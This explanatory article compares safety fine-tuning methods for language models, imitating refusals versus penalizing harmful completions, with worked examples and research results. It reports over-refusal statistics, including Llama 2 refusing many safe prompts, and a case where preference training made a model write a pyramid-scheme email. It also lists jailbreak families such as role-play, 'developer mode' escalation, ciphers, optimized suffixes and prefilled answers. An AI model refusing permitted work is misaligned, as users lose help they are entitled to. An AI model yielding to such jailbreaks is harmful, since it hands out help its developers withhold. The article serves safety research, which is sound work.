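# Penalizing harmful completions versus imitating refusals: which makes a language model safer beyond its training data

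## Two ways to train a model away from harmful answers

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus, a stage called pretraining. Instruction fine-tuning then adapts it to a question-and-answer format, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) observes that the model will at this point attempt any task within its abilities that a user can describe. Developers therefore add safety training so that the model withholds help with weapons, fraud, stalking and the like.

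Developers have two basic ways to train a model away from harmful answers. One is to collect written refusals to harmful requests and train the model to imitate them. The other is to penalize harmful completions by training the model to give them less probability. A harmful completion is an answer, or part of one, that gives help the developer wants withheld. Many training recipes combine both methods.

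Any safety dataset covers only a small fraction of what people ask, so the interesting behaviour is how a model responds to prompts outside it. Imitation trains the model to produce refusals after certain prompts, while a penalty trains it not to produce harmful completions. Advocates of the penalty hope that its effect carries over to prompts missing from the dataset.

### How a model assigns probability to an answer

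A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the prompt and on the part of the answer already written, and the software picks the next token from that distribution, usually with some randomness. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps, as *SPS* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, sets out. For a prompt x and an answer y of n tokens:

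P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so even a fluent and typical answer has a tiny probability. For example, a hundred tokens at 0.9 each come to about 0.00003. If one token has a probability of one in ten million, the model will almost never produce that exact text, however likely the other ninety-nine are. The opening also matters a great deal because the probability of every later token depends on it, so the model is likely to refuse after "I'm sorry" and to give instructions after "Here are the steps".

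Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers from which it computes these probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts them to make an example answer more probable, token by token, while a penalty adjusts them to make a harmful answer less probable. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an adjustment made for one example also affects its answers to other prompts. Safety training can therefore work on requests outside its data, but it can also damage harmless answers.

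Penalizing harmful completions can suppress harmful answers to requests outside the training data while barely changing harmless answers. In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, a Tsinghua University study, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B with this penalty, alongside refusals and ordinary helpful answers. In an answer to a harmful request that was not in the training data, the probability of one token in the stock opening "Here are some ways to" fell from 0.230 to about two in a hundred billion. The probability of "Here" at the start of a harmless answer about business etiquette in Japan only fell from 0.934 to 0.928.

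One of the milder requests in that study asks how to disable the GPS tracker on a rental scooter. A refusal begins "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request" and perhaps adds that tampering is illegal. A harmful completion gives the steps, after an opening such as "Here are the steps". Imitation needs only the request and the refusal, while a penalty needs the request and the harmful completion. A preference pair combines the request with both answers, marking the refusal as preferred and the harmful completion as rejected. In the usual procedure, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarizes, human annotators choose between two answers, and training then raises the probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones. These penalties, also called negative gradients, are common well beyond safety work; *Learning Dynamics of Deep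 Learning* (2025) calls them ubiquitous in the fine-tuning of language models.

Imitating refusals takes little data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing earlier experiments by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that refusals making up about 5% of the fine-tuning data are often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. Refusals also vary very little. Jain and colleagues represented all of them with a single token in the artificial language they built to study safety training. If the right output is nearly constant, a model trained by imitation mostly has to learn to recognize which requests call for it.

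### The case for a penalty, and the case against

A model trained to refuse harmful requests must first recognize them, and its judgment can change with the wording. In the OpenAI report *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse, the same technical question about pyrotechnics in two wordings. The model answered the neutral wording in full and refused the slightly more suspicious one.

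Zhang and colleagues propose to target the harmful answers themselves. They argue that prompts vary without limit, but the harmful answers to them mostly resemble one another. A user can put the scooter question into a film script, claim to be testing the lock for the rental company, or translate it into Zulu, but a useful answer still has to name the same tracker and the same few ways of stopping it. If training makes that small set of answers improbable, the wording of the prompt should matter much less.

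The argument is weaker when a request has a large family of possible harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this for requests such as persuasive articles that falsify history, where two harmful answers may share no claims. The argument also assumes that the model treats two answers as related even when their words differ. An answer in Zulu shares few tokens with its English counterpart, so penalizing the English text can affect the Zulu answer only through representations the two share in the model.

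The main objection to a penalty is that it doesn't specify what the model should say instead. When someone asks about the scooter, the penalty makes the steps improbable, but nothing in it makes the text that replaces them a polite refusal. When Zhang and colleagues removed the refusal examples from their method and kept the penalty, both of their models responded to harmful requests with meaningless repetition, such as "useruseruser". *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) also reports that negative preference optimization, roughly the rejected half of preference training used alone, did not work well on its benchmarks even after much tuning. That is weaker evidence, since the problem may have been the tuning rather than the method.

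Training with a penalty also requires ordinary prompts with helpful answers, known as retain data. Zhang and colleagues found that general performance dropped significantly without this data. Experiments therefore usually compare imitation alone with imitation plus a penalty, and seldom test a penalty by itself. Even the objective that Jain and colleagues call "unlearning" includes a term that raises the probability of the preferred answer.

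OpenAI's safe-completion training shows one way to fill the gap. During reinforcement learning, Yuan and colleagues score each answer for safety and helpfulness, both from 0 to 1, and multiply the scores. An answer with a safety score of zero therefore gets a total of zero however helpful it is, but a refusal that explains itself and offers a legitimate alternative can score well. The answer to the scooter request might direct the user to the rental company's privacy settings. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of research that is also moving from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives. In a controlled comparison that held the model design and the amount of safety training constant, Yuan and colleagues found that safe-completion training produced safer answers than refusal training on ambiguous requests and similarly safe answers on openly malicious ones. But their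 method changes both which answers are penalized and which are rewarded, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain comes from the penalty.

### Four kinds of unseen context

"Beyond the training data" can mean several things, and a method may cope with one of them and fail on another.

The simplest case is a harmful topic that the safety data didn't cover. For example, the data might cover theft, but the user asks about something else harmful. Zhang and colleagues tested this with *HarmBench* (2024), a standard collection of harmful requests. They trained on 100 of its requests and tested on a separate 100.

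A new disguise keeps the topic but changes how the request is worded. For example, the safety data contained the scooter question as a plain question, and the new prompt puts it inside a story. Prompts designed to get a harmful completion from a model trained to refuse are called jailbreaks.

Safety training may not cover harmful requests written in a new language or format. Jain and colleagues point out that safety datasets are much smaller and less varied than pretraining data and are generally in English, although the model can process many other languages and encodings. It can therefore process a request in a form that it was never trained to refuse.

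A typical refusal example shows the model declining from the first word, so it contains no case in which the model has already written two sentences of harmful instructions and should stop. A penalty dataset contains complete harmful answers, so the penalty can also act on tokens in the middle. In theory this gives the penalty an advantage, but how much it helps in practice is uncertain.

Real tests often combine these changes. A translated request on a new topic differs from the training data in both language and topic, so if the model fails, a tester can't tell from that failure alone which change caused it.

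### The jailbreaks used in tests

Most studies use attacks from the same pool. The descriptions here follow Zhang and colleagues and *TERM* (2026), a paper on a jailbreak defence.

- Role-play prompts ask the model to answer as a character without scruples.
- Privilege-escalation prompts tell the model that it is in a developer mode or some other unrestricted state.
- Attention-shifting prompts wrap the request in a harmless-looking task or restrict the form of the answer.
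- Reformatting prompts change the structure of the request, for instance by dividing it into parts.
- Cipher prompts carry the request in encoded form.
- Multilingual prompts put the request into languages where safety training is thinner.
- Optimized suffixes are strings of tokens that an algorithm selects and appends to the request; the best-known method is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient).
- Automated rewriting methods, such as AutoDAN and PAIR, revise a readable prompt repeatedly in search of a version that works.
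- A prefilled answer is an opening that already complies, written by the tester, from which the model must continue.

Jain and colleagues, following Wei and colleagues, divide jailbreaks into two kinds. Some create competing objectives, where the model's training to follow instructions conflicts with its training to refuse. Others, such as those that use ciphers or rare languages, rely on mismatched generalization, where the model can handle an input that its safety training doesn't cover.

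### Attack success rate, over-refusal and perplexity

Attack success rate is the share of attempts that yield an answer judged harmful. Nearly every comparison of safety methods relies on it, but it is less reliable than it looks because it depends on who or what judges the answers. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested requests in languages such as Zulu and Hmong on three models. A check for refusal phrases counted 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%), while a language model applying stricter criteria counted 4 (2.7%). The researchers also read one model's final responses and found that 31 of 50 merely translated the request back into English.

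The number of attempts matters too. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. At p = 0.01, that is about 60% for 90 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2, an older Meta model, 50 undisguised harmful requests 100 times each, and the stricter judge flagged at least one answer as harmful for half of the requests. Some of those may be false alarms, which also accumulate over many attempts, but a single refusal is weak evidence that the model will keep refusing when asked 100 times.

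Automated judges disagree even about the same outputs. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight judges to the same 1,040 responses and got attack success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. Two of the eight reversed the order of the two models tested. The classifier that comes with HarmBench missed 21 of the 48 responses that a human annotator had marked as harmful, many of them misinformation. Zhang and colleagues scored their models with that same classifier, so their rates may be too low for misinformation. The human labels are only a reference point because they came from one person.

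Comparing rates across papers is riskier still. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken it to comparing one drug's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate. Differences between methods are far more trustworthy when they come from a single experiment with the same requests, judge and number of attempts.

A low attack success rate also proves little by itself, because a model that refuses everything or produces gibberish scores zero. Tests for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, can identify models that refuse everything. The standard one is *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which has 250 safe prompts that look dangerous and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. For example, "kill a Python process" is safe, but "kill a person" is not. With its original system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a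 conversation), Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Neither the verb nor the noun alone determines whether a request is harmful. Jain and colleagues note that designing a bomb is harmful, while designing a bicycle and recounting the history of bombs are both fine. Over-refusal tests judge each prompt separately, and *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out that they can miss cases where a small rewording changes whether the model refuses.

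A model that refuses more is not necessarily safer. Across 21 open-weight models, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found almost no correlation between over-refusal and compliance with harmful prompts (r = −0.032). On one benchmark, Airavata refused 40.70% of harmless prompts and still complied with 11.70% of harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80% and complied with 0.16%. These comparisons are between models from different makers, and there can still be a trade-off within a single model. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the safety training methods they tried raised over-refusal.

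Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model, and computing it doesn't require a judge. It is the exponential of the average −log P over the tokens. A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 1, and a perplexity of 10 corresponds to an even choice among ten options at each step. Zhang and colleagues had an uncensored model write harmful answers to their unseen requests. Under a version of Llama-3.1 that they had fine-tuned only on ordinary helpful data, those answers had a perplexity of 1.71, equivalent to a probability of about 0.58 per token. After training with the penalty, the perplexity was about 589,000, so the model had become very unlikely to write those particular texts. However, a few near-impossible tokens can produce much of that rise, and another wording of the same advice may remain much more probable.

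## How each training loss changes the probabilities

Each training step slightly adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, a number calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to the training text. Imitating refusals and penalizing harmful completions use different loss formulas, and the penalty has several versions. These formulas differ mainly in how strongly each step changes the probabilities and in whether the changes ever stop.

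### Logits, gradients and an example with four answers

At each position the network gives every token a score called a logit, written z. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Raising a token's logit by 1 multiplies its probability by about 2.72, and the formula then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Because of this rescaling, a token can gain probability when another token's logit falls, even if its own logit doesn't change.

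The gradient of a loss gives its slope with respect to each number that training can change, and a training step moves those numbers downhill. Write ∇log P(y) for the direction that raises the log-probability of an answer y fastest. For a refusal r and a harmful answer h, every loss in this section then produces a step of the same form:

step = a × ∇log P(r) − b × ∇log P(h)

The weights a and b set how strongly the step pushes the probability of the refusal up and that of the harmful answer down. Some losses keep these weights fixed, and others change them during training.

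Suppose a model has only four possible answers to the question about disabling a rental scooter's GPS tracker. It gives a refusal a probability of 0.20, a harmful answer A 0.50, a paraphrase B with the same harmful advice 0.25, and some other text 0.05. Each answer is a single token with its own logit, and every training step has size one. In practice, steps are much smaller and answers share nearly all of the model's weights. The four answers here share none, a simplification that matters a great deal.

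### Imitating refusals

Supervised fine-tuning on a refusal uses the loss

L = −log P(r | x)

so a = 1 and b = 0. The loss is zero when the model is certain to refuse and grows as the refusal becomes less likely. A step raises the refusal's logit by 1 minus its probability and lowers every other logit by that answer's own probability, which matches the derivation in *Straight to the Gradient* (2021). In the example the changes are +0.80 for the refusal, −0.50 for A, −0.25 for B and −0.05 for the other text. Multiplying 0.20 by e^0.80 gives 0.445, and treating the other three in the same way and rescaling gives 0.45, 0.31, 0.20 and 0.05.

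Both harmful answers lost probability although neither appeared in the training example. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) calls this implicit suppression, since probabilities must add up to 1 and raising the target's probability therefore lowers those of its competitors. The step also shrinks as training succeeds, so once the refusal has a probability of 0.95, its logit rises by only 0.05.

### Plain gradient ascent on harmful text

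The simplest penalty reverses the sign of the loss for imitation and applies it to a harmful answer:

L = log P(h | x)

Researchers call this gradient ascent because it increases the ordinary loss instead of reducing it. Here a = 0 and b = 1. A step lowers the harmful answer's logit by 1 minus its probability and raises each other answer's logit by that answer's probability. Penalizing A therefore changes the four logits by +0.20, −0.50, +0.25 and +0.05. The probabilities become 0.27, 0.33, 0.35 and 0.06, which makes the paraphrase the model's most likely answer.

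B gained more than the refusal because it started with a higher probability. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves that penalizing a token raises each alternative's logit in proportion to that alternative's current probability, so the most likely alternative gets the largest boost. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) proves that when a model has a handful of dominant outputs and a step penalizes one of them, most of the removed probability goes to the other dominant outputs.

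The same penalty can therefore help or backfire, depending on the model's starting probabilities. If the refusal had started at 0.25 and the paraphrase at 0.20, the step would have made the refusal the most likely answer, at 0.35. *ExPO* (2025) similarly concludes that, in training models to reason, penalties alone are ineffective unless the model already gives the correct output a high probability.

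Gradient ascent also has no stopping point, because the log of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. In the example, the first step pushes A's logit down by 0.50. When A has a probability of 0.01, the push is 0.99, so the push grows as A becomes less likely. Other penalties avoid this. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives a push of p × (1 − p) for a penalized token in reinforcement learning, which fades as the token's probability p approaches zero.

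Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, showed how much damage the constant push can do. They studied unlearning, which means removing the influence of chosen training data, on a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on all 200 and then used gradient ascent to make it forget some of them. When the target was 1% of the authors, forgetting was best after the sixth step and then got drastically worse. In a run with 5%, the model's general ability soon dropped to zero and it wrote gibberish. Forgetting can get worse because the benchmark compares the model with one that never saw the data, and such a model would still write fluent sentences.

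They call this catastrophic collapse. They also proved that, for a simple logistic regression, gradient ascent moves the model away from its starting point at a constant rate, no matter how thoroughly it has already removed the target.

### Unlikelihood training

In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) tried to stop language models from repeating themselves. They trained a 16-layer model on Wikipedia articles in the ordinary way and had it continue passages by always choosing the most likely word. About 44% of the four-word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text. One continuation began with a list of languages and then just repeated the word "Portuguese".

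Their remedy adds a loss for each unwanted token c:

L = −log(1 − P(c | x))

The unlikelihood loss rewards the model for putting probability on any other token. Its weight is b = p / (1 − p), the odds of the unwanted token. The weight is 9 when p = 0.9 and about 0.01 when p = 0.01, so unlikelihood strongly lowers the probability of probable tokens and barely changes that of improbable ones. A has a probability of exactly 0.5, so its weight is 1 and the first step is identical to gradient ascent.

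Welleck and colleagues combined the penalty with training on the correct next word. At each position, they penalized the earlier words of the passage. That reduced the repeats to 28%, and a further 1,500 updates reduced them to about 6%. About half of those updates penalized repeated sequences in the model's own continuations, and the rest continued the earlier training, with its penalty on repeated words. Perplexity on held-out text rose only from 25.64 to 26.72. The result shows that a penalty can greatly reduce an unwanted behavior with little additional training and without ruining the model, although a repeated phrase is far easier to identify than harmful advice.

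Welleck and colleagues also worked out the effect on bystanders, the tokens that are neither the target nor penalized. With equal weight on the two terms, the combined step raises the logits of all bystanders when the unwanted token's probability is above 0.5 and lowers them when it is below 0.5. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) criticizes the token-level version of the loss because it can make irrelevant tokens more likely in this way. In the four-answer example, A's probability is exactly 0.5, so imitating the refusal while penalizing A leaves B's logit unchanged, and the resulting probabilities are 0.53, 0.18, 0.24 and 0.05.

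### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the older procedure, which trains a separate reward model on human choices and then trains the language model to earn a high reward. A limit keeps the language model close to a reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage, and a number β sets how strict the limit is. The best possible model under those rules gives each answer a probability proportional to

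P_ref(y | x) × exp(reward / β)

Solving for the reward gives β log(P / P_ref), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt, so DPO can do without the reward model. With the refusal as the preferred answer, its loss is

L = −log σ(m), where m = β log [P(r | x) / P_ref(r | x)] − β log [P(h | x) / P_ref(h | x)]

and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The margin m measures how far training has widened the gap between the two answers.

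The gradient gives both answers the same weight, a = b = β × σ(−m). At the start, m is zero and σ(−m) is 0.5. With β = 1, the first step in the example raises the refusal's logit by 0.5 and lowers A's by 0.5, so the probabilities become 0.35, 0.33, 0.27 and 0.05. The logits of B and the other text do not change, and their probabilities rise slightly only because of the rescaling.

As the gap widens, σ(−m) shrinks towards zero, reaching 0.1 when m is about 2.2. With β = 1, this happens when the ratio of the refusal's probability to A's has grown ninefold. With β = 0.1, the ratio must grow by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. This is a modest change for a long text. If it came entirely from a harmful answer of 100 tokens, each token would need to lose only about a fifth of its probability.

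β controls how far DPO suppresses the rejected text. In the Tsinghua study, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with a large and a small β, then measured the perplexity of harmful answers to requests outside the training data. The perplexity was 2.2 with the large β and about 855,000 with the small one. A comparison that reports a single DPO result without its β omits one of the main factors behind that result.

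Rafailov and colleagues found the fading weight important because a version without it could make the model degenerate. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) object in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* that the same fading is a drawback for safety. DPO stops raising the refusal's probability once the gap is wide, even if the refusal is still improbable. In the example, a refusal at 0.80 with A at 0.02 has the same loss as a refusal at 0.04 with A at 0.001, but in the second case the model would nearly always write B or the other text.

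When each answer has its own logit, a DPO step always raises the probability of the preferred answer, here the refusal. This isn't guaranteed when answers share weights, because a change that lowers the probability of the rejected answer may also lower that of the preferred one. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) gives a toy case in which DPO drives both probabilities to zero, and adding the ordinary imitation loss on the preferred answer prevents the fall. Researchers have also seen preferred answers lose probability in full-size models.

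### Negative preference optimization

Zhang, Lin and colleagues built negative preference optimization (NPO) by deleting the preferred answer from DPO:

L = −(2/β) log σ(−β log [P(h | x) / P_ref(h | x)])

Let ρ be the harmful answer's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model. Differentiating the loss gives a = 0 and

b = 2ρ^β / (1 + ρ^β)

Before training, ρ is 1, so b is 1 and the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. As the harmful answer becomes less likely, b falls towards zero. With β = 1, b is 0.18 after a tenfold drop in the answer's probability and 0.02 after a hundredfold drop. A smaller β makes b fall more slowly. With β = 0.1, b is still 0.77 after a hundredfold drop, and as β approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent.

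NPO's loss cannot fall below zero, so lowering a completion's probability further reduces the loss less and less. Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved that in the logistic regression where gradient ascent drifts at a constant rate, NPO's drift grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Their experiments with the invented authors were consistent with this result. When the model had to forget 10% of the authors, NPO with retain data was the only method that forgot them to a meaningful degree while preserving most of the model's general ability. Because those tests concern invented facts, they are more direct evidence of NPO's stability than of its value as a safety method.

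### ORPO

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, wanted to avoid DPO's separate stages and its reference model. They train on the preferred answer as in ordinary fine-tuning and add a small term that compares the odds of the two answers:

L = −log P(r | x) + λ × [−log σ(log(odds(r) / odds(h)))], where odds(y) = P(y | x) / (1 − P(y | x))

For answers of several tokens, the odds use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a long answer does not automatically have tiny odds. The number λ sets the strength of the comparison. With δ = 1 / (1 + odds(r) / odds(h)), the weights are

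a = 1 + λδ / (1 − P(r)) and b = λδ / (1 − P(h))

The imitation part keeps its weight of 1 throughout. The factor δ approaches zero once the refusal's odds are far above the harmful answer's, so the penalty stops much as DPO's does. The fraction 1 / (1 − P) grows as P rises, so it amplifies the gradient for likely answers, although Hong and colleagues describe it as doing so when P is low. With λ = 0.1, the value they used for the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, the first step gives probabilities of 0.49, 0.26, 0.20 and 0.05. These are close to the results of plain imitation, which fits their claim that a minor penalty is enough.

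The ORPO paper uses odds because a ratio of probabilities, which DPO uses, would require a more extreme contrast between the answers to reach the same loss. The paper argues that such a strong contrast could suppress the rejected text too far and damage the output of a model that is still learning to hold a conversation. Its main tests measured instruction-following and general preference, so they provide little evidence about refusals.

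### What ten steps do when answers share no weights

The effect of the changing weights only shows over several steps, so the results below are for the same example after ten steps, with β = 1 for DPO and NPO and λ = 0.1 for ORPO.

| Training | Refusal | Harmful answer A | Paraphrase B | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Imitating the refusal | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
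| Gradient ascent on A | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Unlikelihood on A | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| NPO on A | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| DPO, refusal over A | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| ORPO, refusal over A | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Imitating the refusal plus NPO on A | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Under gradient ascent, the refusal's probability rises to 0.34 by the third step and then collapses, because the paraphrase's lead grows faster as it gets larger. Unlikelihood and NPO use weights that shrink during training, which slows this process, but the paraphrase still ends up as the most likely answer. The refusal ends up most likely under every method that includes it in the loss.

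Adding NPO to imitation cuts the probability of A, the penalized text, from 0.03 to 0.01 but leaves B, its paraphrase, at 0.03. So if answers shared no weights, penalizing a harmful text would not make a paraphrase less likely, and using the penalty alone would make the paraphrase more likely. If penalizing one harmful text also makes unseen harmful text less likely, the reduction must come from representations that the two share.

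### How shared weights carry a change to other text

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* uses a formula that separates the loss from the sharing. After a small step on a training prompt x with answer y, the change in the log-probabilities at another prompt x′ is approximately

Δ log P(· | x′) = −η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x, y)

Here η is the step size and G is the slope of the loss with respect to each logit at the training prompt, the part that the choice of loss controls. The matrix K describes how much each logit at x′ moves when a change in the weights moves one logit at x. The matrix A(x′) rescales the probabilities so that they still add up to 1.

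The ten-step results assume that K links no answer to any other. Suppose instead that A and B overlap, so that moving one logit by 1 also moves the other by some fraction. With an overlap of 0.5, one step of gradient ascent on A leaves B's logit unchanged, but B still rises from 0.25 to 0.28 because of the rescaling. With an overlap of 0.8, B falls slightly, to 0.24. A penalty on A therefore lowers B only when the overlap is strong, and A then falls less, to 0.42 instead of the 0.33 it reaches without overlap.

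Large models can evidently have that much overlap, because the Tsinghua group's penalty made harmful answers to unseen requests far less likely. A training step can change the answers to another prompt only through K.

Imitation also depends on K, because a refusal learned on one prompt spreads to another only if the model represents the two prompts similarly. The effect of a penalty can also spread through similarities among harmful answers. The case for using a penalty depends on these similarities being stronger than those among harmful requests, or harder for a user to disguise.

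### Whether imitation can make harmful answers more likely

Hong and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small Meta model, on only the preferred answers from a public dataset of human preferences about assistant replies. The log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers rose together, and some rejected answers became more likely than the preferred ones. The researchers attributed this to the loss, which does not directly penalize rejected text.

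That explanation is incomplete, because imitation has no direct penalty in the four-answer example either, yet it lowers the probability of every competing answer. The rise in the rejected answers' probability must again come from shared weights. Both answers in such a dataset are conversational replies to the same message, so a model learning to write such replies will give both a higher probability than before. When Hong and colleagues added their odds-ratio term with λ = 1, the rejected answers became less likely, while the probability of the preferred answers rose about as much as it had without the term.

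*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a later work, partly supports this. It tracks the model's confidence in several kinds of response during supervised fine-tuning and reports that the confidence changes direction, at different points for different kinds. An answer outside the training data can therefore gain probability and later lose it, so a single measurement may mislead.

A refusal and a set of instructions have much less in common than two chatty replies, and in the Tsinghua study, imitating refusals did not make harmful answers more likely. But it lowered their average per-token probability only slightly. The perplexity of harmful answers to unseen requests rose from 1.71 to 1.74 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 1.84 to 1.96 for Mistral-7B. For Llama, that change makes a 200-token answer about thirty times less likely, and a drop in the probability of the opening words alone could account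 for it. Once a harmful answer has begun, the rest may therefore be nearly as likely as it was before training.

### Combining the terms with retain data

Recent safety methods mostly add these terms together. Zhang and colleagues wrote all of theirs in the same way, which makes the differences easy to see:

- Imitation: α × refusal loss + retain loss
- DPO: α × DPO loss + retain loss
- Safe Unlearning, their own method: α × NPO-style penalty + γ × refusal loss + retain loss

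The retain loss is the ordinary imitation loss on the retain data, which contained 1,000 conversations, compared with 100 harmful requests. The coefficients α and γ are not comparable between papers. For instance, Zhang and colleagues leave the factor 2/β out of NPO, so the same α gives a weaker penalty in their version when β is small.

Retain data may help a model forget, as well as protect its general ability. Zhang, Lin and colleagues raised the weight on the retain loss from 0 to 2 in tests with invented authors, and to their surprise the model forgot the target data better. They suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of a sensible answer while NPO removes the particular facts. Forgetting got worse again at a weight of 5.

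Zhao, Cai and colleagues designed DOOR (Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal) to address their criticism of DPO. It combines imitation of the refusal with NPO on the harmful answer, so the weight on the refusal stays at 1 however wide the gap between the two answers becomes. In some of its training examples, the refusal comes after the opening of a harmful answer. The total loss is α × DOOR loss + (1 − α) × retain loss.

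A second version, W-DOOR, gives each refusal token its own weight:

βₜ = (P*(token) / P_ref(token))^(1/τ)

P* is a token's probability under a model with stronger safety training, and a DPO-trained model can serve as that model. τ controls how sharply the weights vary. If the safer model makes "Sorry" four times as likely as the reference model does, then with τ = 2 the token counts double. Training therefore gives more weight to words that mark the turn towards a refusal than to routine ones.

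A developer can also apply the terms one after another. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) trains a small add-on for an existing model, first by imitating a safer model's answers and then by DPO, with the safer model's answers preferred over the original model's. Imitation alone kept the text fluent but brought limited safety gains, while DPO alone improved safety but made the writing worse. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a single stage but change DPO's equal weighting of the two answers in each pair. They argue that a model often understands one answer better than the other, and they adjust the weights using mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another.

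SafeDPO addresses a flaw in the data. Annotators often choose the more helpful answer, and for a dangerous request the more helpful answer may be the harmful one. As *Suan* (2026) sets out, SafeDPO therefore attaches a safety label to each answer. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, give its loss as

L = −log σ(m + C × (s_w − s_l))

where m is DPO's margin, s is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one, and the subscripts w and l mark the preferred and rejected answers. If only the rejected answer is unsafe, the extra term is −C, and the model must open a wider gap before the weight fades. With C = 2, the starting weight is 0.88 times β instead of 0.5 times β.

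BSO (Bregman Safety Optimization) is a family of losses that includes SafeDPO as a special case. Before training, BSO reverses the preference in each pair where the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, and it drops pairs where both are unsafe. The dropped pairs contain harmful text that a standalone penalty could have used. The loss has no separate retain term, so the model learns helpfulness from pairs where both answers are safe.

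The members of the family differ only in the weight they give each pair. The default version uses R^(λ+1) + R^(−λ), up to a constant, where λ is a positive setting unrelated to ORPO's λ. For a safe answer preferred over an unsafe one, R starts at e^C and shrinks as the gap between them widens. The first term makes the early push much stronger than DPO's. The second term becomes large when R is very small, so the weight never fades to zero, unlike those of DPO and NPO.

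## Where the removed probability goes

DPO can make a refusal less likely even as its loss falls, because the loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. Suppose the preferred answer, a refusal, starts with a log-probability of −40 and the rejected harmful answer with −45, and training moves them to −60 and −95. The gap grows from 5 to 35, so with β = 0.1 the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.05. But the model is now about 500 million times less likely to write that refusal. Both answers lost probability, so other answers must have gained it.

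In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect "likelihood displacement". The average log-probability of the preferred answers falls even as the loss falls. They call it benign when the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, as when one polite refusal replaces another, and catastrophic when those answers are much worse.

### A model trained to refuse that refused less

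Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most harmful requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to make them refuse more. For each unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, they sampled two answers from the model being trained. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. When both answers had the same label, a reward model picked the better one. They ran DPO on 85% of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

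On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on the test prompts fell by similar amounts. This training had no helpfulness objective, so a trade-off between helpfulness and refusals can't explain the drop.

This happened because the models already refused most of the time, so both answers in the training pair were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. In one case, the user asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. In both sampled answers, Llama declined in one sentence and offered other help, using nearly the same words. DPO then had to make one answer more likely and the other less likely, and after training the model wrote the email.

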